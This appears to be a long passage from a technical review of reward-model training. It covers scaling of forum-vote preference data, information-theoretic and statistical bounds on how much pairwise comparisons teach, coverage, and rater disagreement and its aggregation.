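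The tests on flawed answers pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error, leaves something out or misses the question. The penalty fell as a power law for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same fraction. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known tendency to overrate attractive but wrong answers may come partly from too little training data.

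Factual and technical answers were tested with questions that have a known solution, in mathematics, programming and science, and with tasks that require following precise instructions. The smallest model improved on none of these tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the model with 72 billion parameters improved on all of them. All three had trained on the same pairs, so the difference came from the base model. This is what one would expect if comparisons mainly select among concepts already present, since votes for correct proofs are of little use to a network that cannot tell a correct proof from a false one.

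**Subjective preference.** The last group covers which answer people like better, and it is the closest to helpfulness. The researchers used three sources: choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers; trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset; and helpfulness labels that GPT-4 produced and people checked. On all three, the penalty soon stopped falling or even rose as the data increased. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the one a tenth of its size.

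The penalty also dropped suddenly while the largest model was being trained, after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way of representing preferences, but one drop in one training run is weak evidence for that.

### Whether style explains the flat result

Wang and colleagues think that the subjective tests reward style and that their models learned to ignore it. Their analysis of answer length supports the second claim. In most forum pairs, the longer answer has more votes. Very early in training, the models already predicted 82% of these pairs correctly, compared with 57% of the pairs where the shorter answer had more votes. Over the rest of training, accuracy on pairs won by the longer answer stayed about the same, while accuracy on the others rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of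 the amount of data.

The models first learned that longer answers are better, then learned the exceptions from millions more pairs. If visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to choose long answers with many headings, a model that has stopped relying on length will score lower there.

To test this, the researchers made an allowance for style. For each pair of answers they measured the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages, and they predicted the rater's choice from two parts:

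combined score = a × (difference in reward-model score) + b × (difference in style)

They chose the weights a and b to fit the test data as closely as possible, so every reward model received the best available correction for style, leaving only its ability to judge content.

With this correction, the largest model did better than the middle one on Chatbot Arena, as the style explanation predicts, though it stayed slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels. But adding more training pairs still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open. The HelpSteer2 result also fits their explanation poorly. Correcting for style barely changed it, presumably because its trained annotators were less easily swayed by formatting, yet the penalty on that test did not fall with more data either. Style seems to explain why the larger model appeared no better, but it does not explain why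 millions of extra pairs failed to help.

Some of the apparent mistakes are errors in the tests. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The visitor chose an answer that gave a false proof that it must. The other answer gave a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The WorldPM reward model scored the counterexample higher, and the test counted that as a mistake.

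How many comparisons are useful also depends on whether a helpful answer is supposed to be short. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to select the highest-scoring of 256 answers to each request, then had two AI judges assess the selected answers. One judge, Arena Hard, is instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. By its verdicts, the 72-billion-parameter reward model kept improving until about 10 million pairs. The other, Alpaca Eval, is instructed only to look for the best answer from a human point of view, and its verdicts closely followed length unless the researchers corrected for it. By that standard, the same reward model was at its best after 600,000 pairs.

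### Votes on mathematics and preferences about everything else

StackExchange covers more than 170 subjects. To test whether this mixture was necessary, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics site alone and compared it with one trained on the same number from the whole network. On Chatbot Arena choices, which cover requests of every kind, the mathematics model was 62.9% accurate and the mixed model 62.8%. The mathematics model scored one point lower on RewardBench and two and a half points higher on RM-Bench, another general test. Training on votes about programming produced much the same results.

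Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences do not depend on the subject, and that members of one forum community apply consistent standards whatever they are discussing. This is encouraging for data needs because it suggests that raters do not have to cover every topic people may want help with.

There are reasons to read the conclusion narrowly. An accuracy of 63% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although raters disagree too much for any model to come near 100%. Two models can both reach 63% using a few simple rules, such as favouring longer answers, and these models relied heavily on length early in training. The experiment also changed the topic but not the setting. Answering a stranger's question about calculus is much like answering one about Java, and the readers are similar. Neither task requires comforting a bereaved person or inferring that a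 medical question comes from a doctor.

### Whether the votes replaced later labels

If a reward model can learn a general sense of quality from forum votes, a developer should need fewer paid comparisons afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this on three existing preference datasets of very different sizes. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on it directly and another that had first been trained on the 15 million pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models on two tests, corrected for style.

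| Later dataset | Chatbot Arena choices, without votes | Chatbot Arena choices, with votes | Mathematics answers, without votes | Mathematics answers, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Training on the votes first raised accuracy at predicting people's choices by nearly two percentage points when the later dataset was small and by less than one when it was large. A model trained on 15 million votes and then 7,000 pairs was still less accurate than one trained on the 800,000 pairs of the largest dataset and no votes.

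The columns without votes roughly show the effect of adding direct comparisons. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices was 3.4 points higher with 800,000 pairs than with 7,000. The datasets also differ in where their requests and labels came from, so we can't attribute the whole gain to size.

The larger model gained more than seven points on mathematics with the 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.6 and 2.6 points, depending on the later dataset.

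Some of the improvement in reward models carried over to the language models trained with them. Alibaba's team trained a language model with each of two reward models, one of which had first been trained on the forum votes. On the company's own tests, which follow Arena Hard's method, the language model trained with that reward model scored 64.5 in programming and 78.1 in creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other. On open questions, the two differed by about one point.

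Where the votes helped most, developers can also get a signal in other ways. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can check a calculation or run a piece of code, and that such checks have replaced reward models for much of the work in those fields. Reward models are still essential where nobody can write an accurate rule for a good answer. There, Wang and colleagues expect better ways of collecting and modelling human judgements to help more than collecting millions of extra pairs.

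## Why each further comparison teaches less

Each time Bai and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, their reward models' accuracy rose by about the same amount, so each further comparison added less than the one before. This is partly because a choice between two answers can carry only a little information. It also depends on how much a judgement about one answer helps a reward model score others.

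### The information in one label

A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible results, so its label carries at most one bit, however long the two responses are and however carefully the rater reads them.

Mistakes reduce that amount. If a rater picks the better answer with probability q, the label carries at most

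information in bits = 1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

A label that is right 95% of the time carries at most 0.71 bits of information, and one that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19. A developer with the less reliable raters therefore needs nearly four times as many labels to get the same information.

Both percentages are realistic. Christiano and colleagues assumed their raters would be right at most 95% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on helpfulness about 63% of the time. If both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have to be right about 75% of the time to agree that often. This calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is better, which may not be true when people want different things.

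A label also carries less information when its result was predictable. Suppose a reward model gives one answer a 90% chance of being better, and this probability is well calibrated. Even an error-free label adds only 0.47 bits on average, because it usually confirms the prediction. If the rater is right 75% of the time, the label adds only 0.07 bits. As a reward model improves, more of its training pairs become predictable, unless developers look for pairs where its predictions are still uncertain.

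### Why labels have to apply to more than one answer

Ranking 1,000 unrelated answers from best to worst takes at least 8,530 bits, because there are so many possible orders. This requires at least as many faultless comparisons, or about 45,000 from raters who are right 75% of the time. A typical assistant dataset would have 500 comparisons for 1,000 answers, since each answer appears in only one pair.

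*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots. Chatbot Arena had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, so each chatbot had taken part in more than 26,000 on average. The number of random comparisons needed to score N separate items grows at least as fast as N log N, but reward modelling often has only N/2.

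Reward models avoid this problem by scoring features that many answers share. If raters repeatedly prefer the answer that addresses the question directly, the reward model can apply that preference to every direct answer. How much the model learns from each comparison then depends on how many features there are and how well the comparisons cover them.

### Features, comparisons and the square root

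Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for linear rewards. They assume that a pretrained language model turns each answer into d fixed numbers, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The labels are needed only to find the weights. Leaving out a small term that stabilises the calculation, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most

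error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where n is the number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the bound fails and C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A developer who starts with 5,000 would need 20,000 to halve the bound, 80,000 to halve it again and 320,000 for a third halving. With twice as many features, the same error takes roughly twice as many comparisons.

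The factor γ is the smallest possible product of the chance that a rater picks answer A and the chance that the rater picks answer B, so it is smaller when comparisons can be more one-sided. The product is 0.25 for two equally good answers and 0.045 for answers three points apart, and this drop raises the number of comparisons needed for the same bound about thirtyfold. When raters nearly always pick the same answer, their choices show which answer is better but little about how much better it is. For example, the fitted gap is 3.9 points if raters choose A 98 times out of 100, and 4.6 points if they choose it 99 times.

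For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers of similar quality. However, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that a reward with large margins between answers is easier to learn. The two conclusions are probably compatible, because a large margin makes it easier to see which answer is better but harder to measure by how much.

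The assumption that rewards are linear matters a great deal. For rewards that curve, the bound in Zhu and colleagues includes a term that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave open how to remove it. Sun and colleagues do prove that a neural network's error eventually vanishes, but their guarantee shrinks very slowly when there are many features. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to

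n^(−s/(s + d))

where s measures how smooth the true reward is. With 1,280 features, as in the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, and s = 2, doubling the data reduces this quantity by about a tenth of one per cent. Real reward models learn far faster than that, presumably because pretraining has already arranged answers so that a simple rule separates the good from the bad.

### Coverage

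The error bound also applies only to differences that occur within the compared pairs. If a feature never differs within a pair, the labels contain no information about its weight, and the estimate of that weight can be badly wrong however large n is.

Zhu and colleagues use a case with four possible answers to prove that this can ruin a policy. In the version below, answers differ in two features. Containing a statistic lowers an answer's true reward by 1, and containing an example raises it by 0.1.

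| Answer | Statistic | Example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose every comparison but one is between A and B. Both contain a statistic, so these labels provide evidence only about the value of the example. The remaining comparison, between B and C, provides the only evidence about statistics. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater wrongly prefers B 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward model gives statistics a positive value, and a policy that maximises the model's reward will choose A or B instead of D. More comparisons between A and B cannot correct this. Averaged over the possible labels, the policy loses at least 0.1 points, however large n becomes.

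A cautious estimate avoids the problem. It judges each policy by the weights within the error bound that give that policy its lowest score, instead of using only the best-fitting weights. Statistics appear in just one informative comparison, so their weight could be very low, and any answer that contains a statistic scores badly. By then the weight of the example is known precisely, and D's score depends only on that weight, so the cautious policy chooses D. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

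The cautious policy needs comparisons that cover the features of the best answers, but it doesn't need good coverage of every bad answer. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons. With more comparisons, the plain estimate of the weights became more accurate by their measure, but the policy based on it still did not perform well. The cautious policy's loss shrank towards zero.

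Nobody can run this calculation exactly on a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a similar effect, because it discourages answers unlike those that raters compared. They also suggest choosing new pairs that differ in ways the existing data cover poorly. Christiano and colleagues tried a similar approach, selecting pairs by disagreement, with mixed results.

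Coverage matters even with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true choice probabilities only for pairs that the collection process can produce, and only if some set of scores can represent those probabilities. They also find that learning depends on connectivity, meaning how well chains of comparisons link the answers. If raters only compare A with B and C with D, the labels alone cannot place all four answers on one scale.

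How developers generate the pairs therefore matters as well as how many they collect. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same framework to pairs built by sampling N answers and picking the best. N affects both the margins and the connectivity, and therefore what a model can learn from a fixed number of comparisons.

### Asking about more than two answers

Raters can also provide more information per judgement. Choosing the best of four texts provides up to two bits, and ranking all four provides up to 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 such choices of the best of four to teach a cheerful style, which provided at most 10,000 bits in total.

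When raters rank several answers, developers can split each ranking into pairs or fit the whole ranking at once. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods find the right weights, but that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets. In their simulations, its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. They cite earlier advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

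Some facts about preferences cannot be learned from any number of pairwise comparisons. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise choices are not enough to identify correlations between the rewards of different answers, which arise, for example, when people who especially value one answer also tend to value another. These correlations can be identified if people choose the best of three answers instead.

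### A ceiling on how much answers can improve

Developers want an accurate reward model as a means to better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much M comparisons can improve a policy's answers, whatever learning method the developer uses.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large collection of possible answers, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. If p is 0.01, for instance, one answer in a hundred is a candidate for any particular prompt. The starting policy chooses among the candidates without knowing their quality, so its answers are average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K. The average gain in quality is then at most

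gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The part that depends on the data follows in four steps.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.
2. On average, at most 2pM of those answers suit a new prompt.
3. Because the qualities are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, and its expected quality remains average.
4. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM candidates.

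The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws grows, because exceptional values are so rare. To put a limit on it, Aouad and colleagues take any positive number t and consider the average of e^(t × gain). This average cannot exceed the sum over all the candidates, which is (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2), where the 1 allows for falling back on an average answer. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

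gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The table gives this ceiling for p = 0.01 when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Compared answers that suit a prompt, on average at most | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.3σ |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 4.5σ |
| 100 million | 2 million | 5.4σ |

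The first 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3σ, and the next 990,000 raise that limit by only 1.2σ. One more comparison raises the limit by less than a hundredth as much at one million as it does at 10,000.

If the policy stays close to its starting point, the KL budget K limits the gain instead. Bai and colleagues mostly chose the best of 16 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the gain cannot exceed 1.9σ however many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls.

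These ceilings may be well above what a developer can reach. To prove that the same kind of growth is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a fixed set of answers. One million comparisons can rank 1,414 answers this way. With p = 0.01, about 14 of them suit a given prompt, and the best of those 14 is on average 1.7σ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 4.5σ. One hundred million comparisons can rank 14,142 answers and give about 2.6σ, compared with a ceiling of 5.4σ. The ceiling comes within about 1.4 times the guaranteed gain only when the number of comparisons is extremely large.

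Random mistakes by raters don't change this pattern of growth. Each answer in the fixed set is compared with every other one, so its share of wins averages out many individual errors. But the mistakes do lower the guaranteed gain, and the pattern takes more comparisons to appear.

### What overlap could mean for helpfulness

The formula always multiplies the number of comparisons by p, so a hundredfold drop in overlap between prompts has the same effect as a hundredfold drop in data. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, one million comparisons allow a gain of 3.3σ, the same as 10,000 comparisons allowed at the higher p.

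The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests why helpfulness might take more comparisons to learn than a backflip, although they do not apply it to that question. Every comparison for the backflip concerned the same task, so p was in effect 1, and 900 comparisons would give a ceiling of 3.9σ. For an assistant, a good reply about ibuprofen is not a candidate when someone asks for help with a wedding speech, so p would be below 1. If p were 0.0001, the same ceiling would take 9 million comparisons. Nobody has measured p for helpfulness, so 0.0001 is only an illustration. Aouad and colleagues call p a "stylized measure" of overlap and say it is not central to their analysis.

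### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a simulated rater based on a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The model's scores, called the gold reward, stood in for true human judgement and determined every label. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and grouped the answers into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

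The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For many values of N, they picked the answer that the reward model scored highest out of N, and they recorded the highest average gold reward reached. They also tried a smoother method that gives high-scoring answers more weight instead of picking a single answer.

For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two best curves.

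The researchers repeated the training with 33.6% of the labels reversed at random. For the smallest reward models, log M then fitted slightly better than √log M (95.4% compared with 95.1%), but no difference between the two curves was statistically significant at that size. For the larger models trained on error-free labels, √log M fitted better, and the difference was significant.

The log M and √log M curves are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ by only about 4% of the total rise at the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. They would diverge with far more data, though neither levels off completely. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would add 111% of the rise seen in the experiment if gains follow log M, and 85% if they follow √log M.

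The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons for each. This also widened the range of requests, so we cannot tell from the results whether the gain came from the extra comparisons or the wider range. Datasets of human comparisons for assistants usually have only a few comparisons per prompt. No one has tested whether 300,000 prompts with one comparison each would teach more than 1,000 prompts with 300 each.

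### Learning by similarity

The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Taken literally, it implies that the policy should have done no better than average in these experiments, because the test prompts and their candidate answers hadn't appeared in any comparison. But the gains were substantial and grew with the data, so the reward models must have learned from similarities between answers, which the theory excludes.

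One can keep the formula by reading pM more loosely, as the number of comparisons relevant to a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues hint at this when they describe p as a notion of how well preferences generalise across prompts. But p then depends on the reward model and its pretraining as well as on the data, and the proof no longer applies. The formula fits the growth closely, but that does not explain why the growth takes that form. The bell curve is also only approximate, since the gold rewards were skewed towards low values in the four test prompts the researchers examined.

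Zhu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, answers are related through a fixed list of features, so a single comparison can improve the estimated score of every answer. With good coverage and a cautious policy, quality approaches the best possible. The number of situations matters only if the features' weights change from one situation to another, as the value of warmth does. If 100 kinds of situation each needed their own weights for the same 1,280 features, there would be 128,000 weights to learn, and reaching the same error bound would take about 100 times as many comparisons.

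Real reward models lie somewhere between these extremes. In forum experiments by Wang and colleagues, votes on mathematics predicted preferences on other subjects about as well as votes on a mixture of subjects did. This suggests that many weights carry over, at least from one kind of question to another.

Aouad and colleagues used no human-labelled comparisons in their experiments, and they name human preferences as a subject for future work. Even their noisy labels came from a single consistent standard with independent errors, which tended to cancel out, as mistakes shared by most raters would not.

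## Raters who disagree and the limits of a single score

A simulated rater applies one standard to every pair, but two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), paid raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. Two raters picked the same summary about 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other about as often.

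Some of this disagreement comes from raters' mistakes, which a reward model can average out over many labels. Raters also disagree because they want different things, and the average may then be a preference that few of them hold.

### How often raters agree

Later projects measured agreement on a wider range of tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters either for one overall preference or for separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. For *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, researchers recruited 16 raters who had each judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly.

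Two datasets cover specialist material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by AI systems. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave people written criteria for comparing answers to legal questions.

| Source | What people compared | How often they agreed |
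|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Raters with each other 72%, researchers with each other 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | Raters who produced the training data 72.6%, a separate group 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | An assistant's answers | Researchers with raters about 63% |
| Dai and colleagues | An assistant's answers | Overall preference 61.7%, helpfulness alone 69.0%, safety alone 66.5% |
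| *HREF* | Answers to 11 kinds of instruction | 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the kind |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 71.4% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers | About 80% |

These rates depend on both the raters and how similar the answers are. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each question, which made agreement harder. The legal figure comes from checking about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), so the true rate could be ten points higher or lower.

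Agreement between raters and researchers varies in the same way. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues report a headline figure of 77%, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats, but give 73% in an appendix. In the earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose the best of four texts, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. A researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time on cheerfulness and 38% on Reddit summaries.

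Some teams report Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa instead of a percentage. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options, agreement of 71.4% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43. Lv and colleagues found higher kappas for law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). That is roughly 75% agreement on law and 67% on the arts.

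Kappa can also be calculated after data cleaning, which makes it easy to misread. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Kappa, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw labels. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average label was zero raised it to 0.878.

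Keeping only the most similar labels necessarily raises agreement, so the final value describes the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how much the raters agreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor with 40,476 samples, reports values above 0.8 for every part of the data, close to those for its predecessor's cleaned labels and far above those for the raw labels.

### What disagreement implies for accuracy

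A reward model with no information about the rater can at best predict the majority's choice on every pair. If 80% of raters prefer the same answer, that prediction is right 80% of the time. But two raters drawn at random agree on that pair only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other.

If g is the rate at which two random raters agree, the best possible accuracy at predicting a single rater's choice lies in this range:

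g ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals g when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper value when they split in the same proportion on every pair.

The formula gives a ceiling of between 72.6% and 83.6% for InstructGPT's raters. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy. This is close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, but it could be as much as 11 points below the ceiling.

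Lv and colleagues call their agreement rate of 71.4% a practical upper bound. Their best system, which writes criteria for each question and then scores the reports against them, reached 65.7%, and they attribute most of its remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But each of their test labels is the majority of three votes, which is usually easier to predict than one person's vote. The upper bound for these labels could therefore lie anywhere between 71% and 92%, and the system may have had much more room to improve than 71.4% implies.

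Comparing several models on the same labels gives better evidence of whether errors come from the raters or the model. *DualEval* (2026) includes such a test, on pairs where people had chosen a clear winner. On 376 general requests, a public reward model predicted the winner 59.6% of the time and a proprietary one 74.2%. On mathematics, they reached 70.8% and 87.5%. Someone who tested only the public model might have blamed the raters for errors that a better model could avoid.

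Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found similar room for improvement with Anthropic's assistant data. The ten models they trained on it all scored below 0.74 on a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then gave the models four more measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the request. With the same labels, the best score rose to 0.84. Flat results such as WorldPM's on subjective preference therefore don't by themselves show that disagreement among raters has set a limit.

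Models perform worse where raters disagree more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared human scores with scores from language models on 500 pairs. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.43 on the full set and 0.25 on the 60% of pairs that raters disputed most. Part of this drop is probably statistical, because average scores on disputed pairs lie closer together, which leaves less variation to predict.

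### Careless error and real difference

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three votes raised agreement from 72% to 77%. This suggests that most pairs had an answer that most raters favoured. If raters had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. If every pair had divided them in the same proportion, agreement would have risen to about 78%, close to the observed figure.

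But a majority vote doesn't show whether the minority misread a summary or valued something else in it. Discussion is more informative. The researchers on that project agreed 65% to 80% of the time when they judged separately, and about 95% after talking the comparisons over. Many of the initial disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out. But colleagues who talk may also settle on a shared convention, so the rise in agreement may overstate how much of the disagreement was error.

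In one of their examples, raters would disagree even if they took more care. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14, and about organising her bridesmaids. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says that she is unsure whether to try dresses on. The other is accurate but mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

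The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary and placed capturing the post's essence above accuracy, but stated that there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. All seven raters could therefore have read the post carefully and still split four to three.

Dai and colleagues reduced this kind of disagreement by asking narrower questions. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they no longer had to decide how much helpfulness was worth a given risk, and they agreed more often on each question than on an overall preference. The developer instead makes that trade-off when combining the two scores.

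The way a question is asked can produce disagreement too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that preferences inferred from ratings conflict significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still showed an overall preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

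### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a momentary lapse of attention. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the hidden context is whether the person asking is a patient or a doctor.

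When raters disagree, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula provably ranks answers by their average win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

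Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C, and the other 40% rank them B > C > A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The fitted scores rank B first, about 0.3 points above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. The fitted scores are less accurate for A against B because they also have to account for B winning every comparison with C.

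If the developer leaves C out of the data, only the 60:40 result remains and A comes first. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the data include C, which nobody ranks first, and on how often raters see each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as either other pair, A comes first even with C included.

It is debatable whether B is the wrong winner. A beats every other answer in a direct vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to select such an answer as a known failure of the Borda count. But 40% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last, so B could be a sensible compromise for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer. The problem is that developers may end up with this compromise without having chosen it.

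Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, the win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to misreport their preferences when a company trains on users' feedback.

The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a practically endless range of answers that shifts during training. The worked example shows how the fitting rule treats a conflict between raters, but we cannot use it to predict the ranking of answers in a large dataset.

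### When averaging works and when it misleads

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that averaging can be harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, and this variation is not too unusual in form, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters. Mistakes that are equally likely on every answer are variation of this kind, so they don't change which answer comes first.

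Averaging raters' preferences gives bad results when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little reading, but it means some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

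If the information leaves 80% of users one point worse off and the other 20% 50 points better off, the average effect is a gain of 9.2 points. If the 20% gained only two points, the average would be a loss of 0.4 points. The comparisons split 80 to 20 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the labels which case is true. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

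A vote records only which answer someone prefers, so the Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme benefits and harms than an average would. This hurts the low-income students in the example. In other cases it is a safeguard, and the authors warn that catering to a small group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Unseen raters and unfamiliar preferences

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns only the tastes of the people who trained it. They split their raters into five groups and predicted each group's choices with a reward model trained on the other four. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unseen raters and 72.4% for raters in the training groups. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from.

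This was encouraging in 2022, but the unseen raters were not very different from the others. All five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The separate group skipped the screening but came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters had not written most of the requests and could have misjudged what the user wanted.

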